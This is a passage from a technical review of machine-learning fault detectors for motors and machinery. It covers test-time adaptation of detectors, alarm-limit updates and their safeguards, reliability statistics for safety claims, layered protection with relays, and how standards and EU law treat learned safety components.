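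These figures overstate the gain. In several tasks, the 54% measures how often the models named the exact condition, while AUROC measures only how well they separate healthy from faulty, which is easier. Goodarzi and Schütze also used 70% of the target data for adaptation, far more than a newly installed machine could provide. Setting a limit that catches 95% of faults also requires examples of those faults. Every adaptation starts from the original networks, so errors can't build up from one update to the next, but someone still has to confirm that the machine is healthy each time.

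### Moving only the alarm limit

A detector can also keep its network and change only the limit. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* trains a network to predict one type of sensor from the others, such as vibration from voltage and current, and uses the prediction error as the score. On a small brushless motor, AUROC was between 0.86 and 1.00 at each speed but only 0.68 with all speeds pooled. Faults usually scored higher than healthy readings at the same speed, but no single limit worked well at every speed.

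The method therefore keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ of the scores for each operating condition. It raises an alarm if a score s exceeds m + κσ, where κ is a constant. Afterwards it updates the mean to

(1 − α) · m + α · s

but only if s was below a second, lower limit, the update gate. It updates σ under the same rule. For a condition absent from training, it starts with values from healthy validation data and, as mentioned earlier, assumes that a healthy machine is still healthy just after the change.

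In the hardest test, the network was trained on data from a 5.5-kilowatt motor at no load and quarter load, then tested at up to full load. At full load, the detector caught every window from a motor with three or four broken rotor bars or a damaged bearing, but the published scores imply false alarms on about 19% of healthy windows. With one broken bar, it caught only 58% of windows. Training at all loads raised this only to 86%, so this fault is hard to detect at full load in any case.

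The gate mainly protects against sudden faults. In that test, α was 0.1 and the gate was at 1.5 standard deviations. If scores rise steadily by r per window, the running mean lags them by r/α, so readings stay below the gate as long as r is less than 0.15 standard deviations, ignoring random variation. The windows are 0.1 seconds long, so if they don't overlap, the limit can follow any fault that raises the score by less than 1.5 standard deviations per second. Most bearing damage develops over days or weeks, so the limit could rise with the score without triggering an alarm. But if the healthy scores in a new condition start well above the gate, hardly any readings pass and the limit barely moves.

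The experiments could not reveal whether the detector slowly learns to treat a developing fault as normal, because the researchers used separate healthy and faulty recordings and shuffled the windows. They also chose α and the limits to maximise F1, which requires labelled faults.

### Choosing which readings to learn from

*Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) updates the network's weights, but only with readings that pass two checks. A frozen copy of the original network labels each reading, and its confidence in the label must exceed 90%. The frozen copy also has an output trained to estimate the machine's torque. This output must stay within 0.05 of its average over the previous 50 readings, because a sudden jump often means the label is wrong. A second copy of the network then learns from the accepted readings and their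 labels.

The group tested the method on a gearbox and a motor, partly at torques beyond the training range. Average accuracy was 91.8% on the gearbox and 90.7% on the motor, compared with 81.5% and 81.0% for an ordinary fixed network. On the gearbox, better training before deployment alone raised the fixed network's accuracy to 86.8%, so the updates contributed five percentage points. The rival online methods started from the weaker network, which makes the comparison with them less fair.

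One of the motor tests shows that updating a network can make it less accurate. A ball in the bearing becomes faulty halfway through the recording, while the motor runs at 40 newton-metres. The fixed network had an accuracy of about 79%, according to the published averages. Three of the online methods scored only 53%, close to the 50% that always answering "healthy" would score if the three stages of the recording were equally long. One of the three was a version of Tent, which adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident. Liu and colleagues' method scored 88%. With a voltage fault, however, the same three methods did better than the fixed network, at about 45% against 37%.

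The method by Liu and colleagues reacts slowly just after a change because the average still reflects the old state. It also needs labelled faults for the original training and was not designed to recognise new types of fault. If the frozen network makes wrong predictions with high confidence for a long time, the second copy will learn the same error.

Even perfect selection of normal readings may not be enough. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed autoencoder with two that kept learning from test data. One learned from readings with low anomaly scores, as a real device could, and the other learned only from readings labelled normal in the data set. The comparison covered 180 combinations of nine data sets (from pumps, servers, spacecraft and other sources), four training settings and five random seeds. Selection by low scores clearly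 improved the ranking of anomalies above normal readings in 27 combinations, and selection by the true labels did so in 90.

Learning from labelled normal readings reduced the reconstruction error on those readings in all 180 combinations, but detection got worse in 75 of them. Suppose the error of an unusual but healthy reading falls from 5 to 3, while that of a faulty reading falls from 6 to 2. The network now reproduces both more accurately, but the healthy reading has the higher error and is ranked as more likely to be a fault.

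The results depended on the data. With true labels, adaptation improved results by an average of 33 percentage points on the pump data and 12 on data from a water-treatment plant, but worsened them by 9 points on data from wearable sensors. Because there were only nine datasets, Mao and colleagues' estimate of the share of cases without a clear gain ranges from 19% to 81%. The large gains on industrial data are a good reason to keep working on adaptation, but without labels there is no way to tell whether a device's machine resembles the pump or the wearable sensors.

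### Whether to update at all

Advocates of adaptation argue that machines keep changing, so the error rates of a detector with fixed weights are bound to get worse. Sun and Fink cite changing surroundings, ageing parts and upgrades. The case of the ship motors supports this argument, since an uncorrected change in cooling could multiply false alarms.

The main objection is that every update creates a new detector that nobody has tested. The earlier 0.1% limit on the miss rate, for example, applies only to the tested weights, which may be gone after a thousand small updates. Errors can also build up. *RDumb* (2023) found that all the test-time methods it examined eventually did worse than a fixed model in some settings, and that returning to the original model at regular intervals worked better. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026)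 describes the final stage as a collapse in which the model predicts only a few classes, whatever the input. A fault detector that collapsed this way could easily classify every input as "healthy".

The objection is strongest against methods that change all the weights. If an update can only add an offset or move the alarm limit, an engineer can calculate the effect of every permitted value before installation. Such an update also preserves the ranking of readings within a given condition. These corrections can't restore sensitivity that a worn sensor has lost, but they suit the many cases where only the healthy baseline has moved. On present evidence, they are the safer choice for a device that has to adapt without supervision.

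### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before learning | absorbing a fault in its first hours | slow faults pass |
| Limit on the total correction | absorbing a fault of any size | larger harmless changes keep causing false alarms |
| Learning only in trusted healthy periods | absorbing faults that appear later | damage may already be present |
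| Reset to the original model | a build-up of errors | useful adjustments are lost |
| Replay of known faults | installing an update that misses them | other faults, or the same ones in new conditions |
| Staged release | a bad update reaching every unit at once | missed faults raise no alarm |

If the correction is limited, the worst case can be calculated. In the earlier example with an alarm limit of 3, software that can subtract no more than 1 from the residuals can raise the miss rate from 2.3% to at most 15.9%. Without a limit, the correction could hide a slow fault entirely. The limit must apply to the total change since the last inspection, because many small corrections can add up to a large one.

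A period should be trusted as healthy only after an inspection, or at least a comparison with similar machines. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) warns that real training data often contain undetected anomalies. It proposes adjusting the model's scores with evidence collected while the detector is in use, instead of retraining the model, but that evidence must distinguish faults from harmless changes.

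Lim and colleagues object that resetting the whole model at fixed intervals discards useful knowledge whether or not the model is close to collapse, so their method chooses when to reset and which parts to reset. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes a statistical test that could help decide when to reset. It raises an alarm when a lower bound on the changing model's error exceeds an upper bound on the original model's error. Without labels, the test has to estimate the error from the model's uncertainty, so it may miss a model that has become confidently wrong.

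Stored readings from known faults can show whether an update has taught the detector to ignore them. Before the update takes effect, the software runs the new version on these readings and rejects it if it misses too many faults. Detecting all of 30 independent faults suggests a miss rate of at most about 10% for faults of that kind. Because the stored readings come from the old conditions, an engineer can also take the change that each fault caused and add it to healthy readings from the new conditions, much as the ship-motor study inserted simulated overheating. This assumes that the fault has the same effect in the new conditions.

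Staged release works better with replay, because alarms from the first few devices can't reveal missed faults, as with the solar inverter. Replay needs little memory. Thirty windows of ten features take 1.2 kB at four bytes per number, and a spare copy of the bench grinder's autoencoder takes about 4 kB. Even the grinder's sensor node could test an update on stored faults and return to the old weights if the update failed.

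## How do engineers and safety standards handle a detector that is valid only in some conditions?

Before a safety engineer can rely on a detector, someone has to show how often its protection will fail. For machinery that runs continuously, the requirement is usually a maximum rate of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and level 3 allows less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. On a motor, a dangerous failure could be overheating that the protection fails to detect, so the winding burns.

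### How many hours a safety claim takes

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of running for T hours without one is

e^(−λT)

At a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% after 30 million hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than this therefore takes about 30 million failure-free hours, or some 3,400 years on one unit. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours.

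A fleet of 1,000 units collects 30 million hours in 3.4 years, but the result applies to each unit only if they all share one operational profile. Suppose the detector fails once in a million hours in 100 units at hot sites and never fails in the other 900. The fleet average is then one failure in 10 million hours. A failure-free record would support that average, but only 3 million of its hours come from the hot sites. For those sites alone, the upper limit on the failure rate is one in a million hours, ten times the fleet average.

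Hours without faults are also weak evidence, because a detector can only miss a fault that occurs. If each motor overheats once in ten years, the fleet's 3.4 years include about 340 cases of overheating, and catching them all would show that the miss rate is at most 0.9%. The claim about 10 million hours no longer holds if faults become more frequent or the detector misses a larger share of them. Each update also restarts the count, so if the manufacturer retrains the network every year, each version collects at most 8.8 million hours, enough to show a rate of about one failure in 3 million hours.

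Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, show that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, add that running several versions of a program side by side does not avoid the long tests needed to demonstrate very low failure rates. Engineers would have to know that the versions fail independently, and no practical experiment can show this at such low rates. Both papers deal with ordinary software, but there is even less reason to assume that two neural networks trained on the same recordings fail independently.

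### Protection that does not depend on the network

Engineers therefore try to design the machine so that nobody has to prove such a low failure rate for the network. They start with a declared operating range, which lists the conditions for which the detector's test results hold. For a pump motor, it might specify loads from 20% to 100%, speeds from 1,200 to 1,800 rpm, cooling air from 5 to 40 °C, the types of bearing and fan, and the position of the sensor. Combinations of these conditions matter too. Five loads, five speeds and four air temperatures make 100 combinations, and if the tests covered only 20 of them, the other 80 need further evidence before engineers can include them in the range.

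A monitor then compares the current speed, load and air temperature with this range. When the motor leaves the range, the monitor marks the detector's output as invalid and alerts the crew, who might otherwise assume that no alarm means the motor is healthy. The monitor can also use the drift tests described earlier. It has no sensor for the type of fan, so the crew needs a written record of the installed parts.

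The next layer is a simple cutoff with its own sensor and no learned parts, such as the fixed temperature limit on the ship motors. It shuts off the power when the limit is exceeded, whatever the network outputs.

The design also needs a safe state, the condition in which the machine can do no harm. For most pumps, the safe state is to have the power off until a person resets the protection. Engineers usually wire the relay so that a broken wire also cuts the power. On other machines, stopping can be dangerous. A ship that loses its propulsion motor in a narrow channel may run aground, so the safe state there may be reduced power and a warning to the bridge.

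### A worked example

Suppose the pump motor has a learned detector that warns the crew, a range monitor, a relay that stops the motor when the winding reaches 130 °C, and a circuit breaker that reacts to excessive current.

| Event | Learned detector | Range monitor | Temperature relay | Breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bearing starts to wear | may warn days ahead | no reaction | reacts only if the winding overheats | reacts only if the motor jams |
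| A cooling duct clogs slowly | may warn early | no reaction | stops the motor at 130 °C | no reaction |
| The motor exceeds the trained speed | output unreliable | marks the output invalid | still works | still works |
| A technician fits a different fan | healthy baseline may be wrong | no reaction | still works | still works |
| A short circuit occurs | too slow | no reaction | too slow | cuts the power in a fraction of a second |

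A relay can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. If such failures occur at a rate λ and the crew tests the relay every τ hours, the average chance that it is out of order when needed is about

λτ / 2

With two such failures per million hours and a yearly test, the relay has a 0.9% chance of failing when it is needed. If the motor overheats once in ten years, the relay fails to stop it about once in 1,100 years, or 10 million hours. The motor is then at the limit for level 3 even without the network.

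If the network catches 80% of the overheating cases before the relay has to act, the rate falls to one in 50 million hours. If conditions change and the network catches nothing, the rate returns to one in 10 million hours. The plant loses its early warnings, but the original safety claim still holds.

This changes if the plant starts to rely on the warnings. Suppose the operators expect the network to alert them, so they run the motor harder and it now overheats once every two years. With the network catching 80% of the cases, the relay still has to act once in ten years, so the burnout rate looks the same. But if the network stops working, the burnout rate is five times as high, and the relay alone no longer meets the requirement.

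### What can defeat several layers at once

The calculation assumes that the network and the relay fail independently. If they share a temperature sensor and it comes loose, both receive a reading that is too low. If both stop the motor through the same contactor (a heavy-duty switch) and its contacts weld together, neither can cut the power. A breaker with its own switch can still cut it, but may not react to slow overheating. Redundant units that run identical software can also fail together, as they did on Ariane 5.

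Maintenance can also affect several layers. A technician may bypass the relay for a test and forget to reconnect it, or install a replacement motor whose insulation tolerates less heat. With the replacement motor, the relay's limit is too high and the network's healthy baseline may also be wrong.

Even a small share of failures with a common cause removes most of the benefit of duplication. Two relays like the one above, tested together once a year, would both be out of order about 0.01% of the time if they failed independently. If 5% of failures affect both, the figure rises to 0.05%. Engineers reduce this share by using separate sensors, power supplies and switches, and preferably by measuring different physical quantities.

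### Voluntary standards and guidance

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, lets a manufacturer use past operation as evidence that a component is "proven in use". The component must have a clearly limited function, and documents must show that its earlier conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. These conditions include the environment, the mode of use, the configuration and the connections to other systems. If they differ, the manufacturer must analyse the differences and may need to run further tests. A solar inverter's record on a laboratory power supply would not be enough evidence for using it on a customer's roof. The manufacturer also needs an effective way to learn of failures, which is difficult when a missed fault produces no alarm.

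The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) gives guidance but sets no requirements. It warns that a model is incorrect if its training data leave out important cases, and that continued learning undermines earlier validation. It suggests measures such as monitoring for drift, switching to another system when the AI becomes unreliable, and using a supervisor that keeps the equipment within safe limits.

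How much evidence a network needs depends on its role. The final draft of ISO/IEC's report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) distinguishes several levels of use, which could apply to the motor as follows.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the motor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | part of the safety system, automated decisions possible | a network stops the motor in place of the relay |
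| A2 | part of the safety system, no automated decisions | a network checks the relay's sensor and reports errors |
| B1, B2 | used only during development | a program helps engineers choose the relay's limit |
| C | outside the safety function but with an indirect effect | warnings reduce how often the relay has to act |
| D | no effect on safety, and kept separate | a network estimates next month's electricity use |

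According to the draft, some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety systems. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, with actual requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, describes part 1 as covering AI inside safety functions, conventional functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In May, DIN still listed part 1 as a project, so manufacturers could not yet rely on a published text.

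ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (PAS 8800, 2024) acknowledges that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed general requirements. Developers instead build an assurance argument for each project, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. The specification covers how to design, check and maintain data sets, collect field data, and periodically reassess the argument. It also provides for validating and approving a retrained model before it returns to service. The specification doesn't cover pump motors, but the same sequence would suit them.

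In aviation, the declared operating range is called the operational design domain, and a developer has to define it for the machine-learning component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its AI concept paper in March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and opened a consultation on them in November 2025. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Neither the concept paper nor a proposal is legally binding.

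### Binding European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). It does not cover machinery on seagoing ships. It also excludes electric motors that fall under the EU's low-voltage rules, but it can cover a complete machine driven by one.

Manufacturers must set the limits of each safety function as part of their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if this could lead to danger, even while the machine is learning. The machine must log new versions of its safety software, and the log must remain available for five years. If a control system has "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, the manufacturer must also enable it to record safety-related decisions, keep those data for a year, and make it possible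 to correct the machine at any time. A detector that adjusts an alarm limit within set bounds would meet these rules more easily than one that learns without restriction.

A European Parliament summary lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in, among the products that need assessment by an independent body. But the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The consultancy blog Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only models that keep learning in use, or also models that a manufacturer trains once and then freezes. Other passages of the regulation mention the machine's "learning phase" and its intended evolution over its lifetime, which fits the narrower reading better but does not settle the question. The maker of a frozen network with a safety function should therefore ask an assessment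 body early.

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I.

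The amendment exempts machinery from most direct duties under the AI Act, but the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves performance or efficiency does not serve a safety function. A detector that only helps schedule repairs may therefore fall outside the definition, especially if an independent relay protects the motor when the detector fails. It would be hard to exclude a detector that is the only protection against a fire.

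For systems that fall directly under the AI Act, units of a model that was on the market before the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining a network counts as a significant change. Technical standards that could help are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, has been published.

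| Document | Status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | second edition from 2010 | voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| TR 5469 | published in January 2024 | guidance only |
| PAS 8800 | published in December 2024 | voluntary, for road vehicles |
| TS 22440 | still in preparation in May 2026 | none before publication, then voluntary |
| EASA's AI specifications | proposed in November 2025 | none as a proposal |
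| Machinery Regulation | mandatory from 20 January 2027 | binding |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | binding |

### Testing each unit at installation

A type test shows that the design can work, but each unit has its own offset. To detect this offset at installation, engineers can run a healthy machine through its declared range and compare the residuals with those from training. As calculated earlier, about 20 independent readings are enough to reveal an offset of one standard deviation, but too few to reveal an offset of 0.1 standard deviations.

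Engineers also need a limit for accepting the unit. In the earlier example with an alarm limit of 3, an offset of +0.5 increases the false alarm rate from 0.135% to 0.6%, and an offset of −0.5 increases the miss rate from 2.3% to 6.7%. If the requirement allows a miss rate of 5%, they have to correct or reject the unit with the −0.5 offset.

The crew cannot learn from healthy readings how strongly this unit responds to a fault, so they should also create safe test faults where possible. They can attach a small mass to a rotor, partly cover an air inlet or create an arc under controlled conditions. To test the relay, they can feed it an artificial temperature signal and check that the motor stops, because a test that ends at the relay's output would miss a welded contactor.

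The new detector can then run alongside the old protection, recording its alarms without acting on them. Ninety days without a false alarm suggest a rate of at most about one a month, if conditions stay representative. The trial gives much weaker evidence about missed faults. If each motor overheats once in ten years, 1,000 motors produce about 25 cases in three months. Even if the detector catches all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11%. A winter trial also provides no evidence about how the detector performs in summer.

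### When to test again

Engineers should decide in advance which changes invalidate the acceptance test. Otherwise a crew may notice a new fan or a different load without realising that it affects the detector.

| Trigger | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or alarm limit | both error rates | the full test set, replay of known faults, silent running |
| Sensor replaced or moved | offset and sensitivity | healthy run and a test fault |
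| Fan, bearing or motor replaced | healthy baseline, and perhaps the relay's correct limit | healthy run and a check of all limits |
| Load or speed outside the declared range | error rates in the new conditions | tests in those conditions before extending the range |
| Sudden rise or fall in alarms | conditions or health of the machine | inspection first, then a healthy run |
| A fault that the detector missed | the estimated miss rate | investigation on every unit with the same weights |

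After an unexplained change, the crew should inspect the machine before resetting the baseline. Until the tests are complete, the plant can ignore the network's output and rely on the relay, perhaps while running the machine at a lower load. This works only if the relay never depended on the network.

### Early warning or safety function?

Engineers disagree about whether a network should ever carry a safety function. One argument for restricting it to early warnings is that few manufacturers can collect the required failure-free hours before the next update. A change in conditions can also disable the same network on many units at once, whereas random relay failures are spread over time. Engineers can usually find the broken part in a failed relay, but the cause of a network's error may remain unclear. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the pilots' association ECA, which rejects the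 idea that labelling a system "AI" justifies less control or understanding.

False alarms also become more serious. In the example, an alarm limit of 3 produces about 19 false alarms a day. A crew could filter these out, but a pump that stopped for each one would be useless, and someone would soon disable the protection.

The case for using a neural network as a safety function is strongest where no simple limit works, as with electric arcs in solar panels and some hotspots in large ship motors. If the network could only issue warnings, a house with an arc would be unprotected unless somebody read the warning and switched off the system in time. A network that stops 90% of arcs prevents most of the resulting fires, even if nobody can show that it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and requiring that proof first would leave people without protection.

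If an independent limit acts in time, the evidence favours using the network only for warnings. Engineers may also let it stop the machine early, provided that it can never delay or block the relay and that unnecessary stops are safe. If no such limit exists, a network can reasonably perform the safety function itself, but with a more modest claim about its reliability. Showing a miss rate below 10% takes 29 independent test faults with none missed, or 290 to cover ten separate operating conditions. A manufacturer can run that many tests, repeat them after an update, and tell customers which conditions the results cover.
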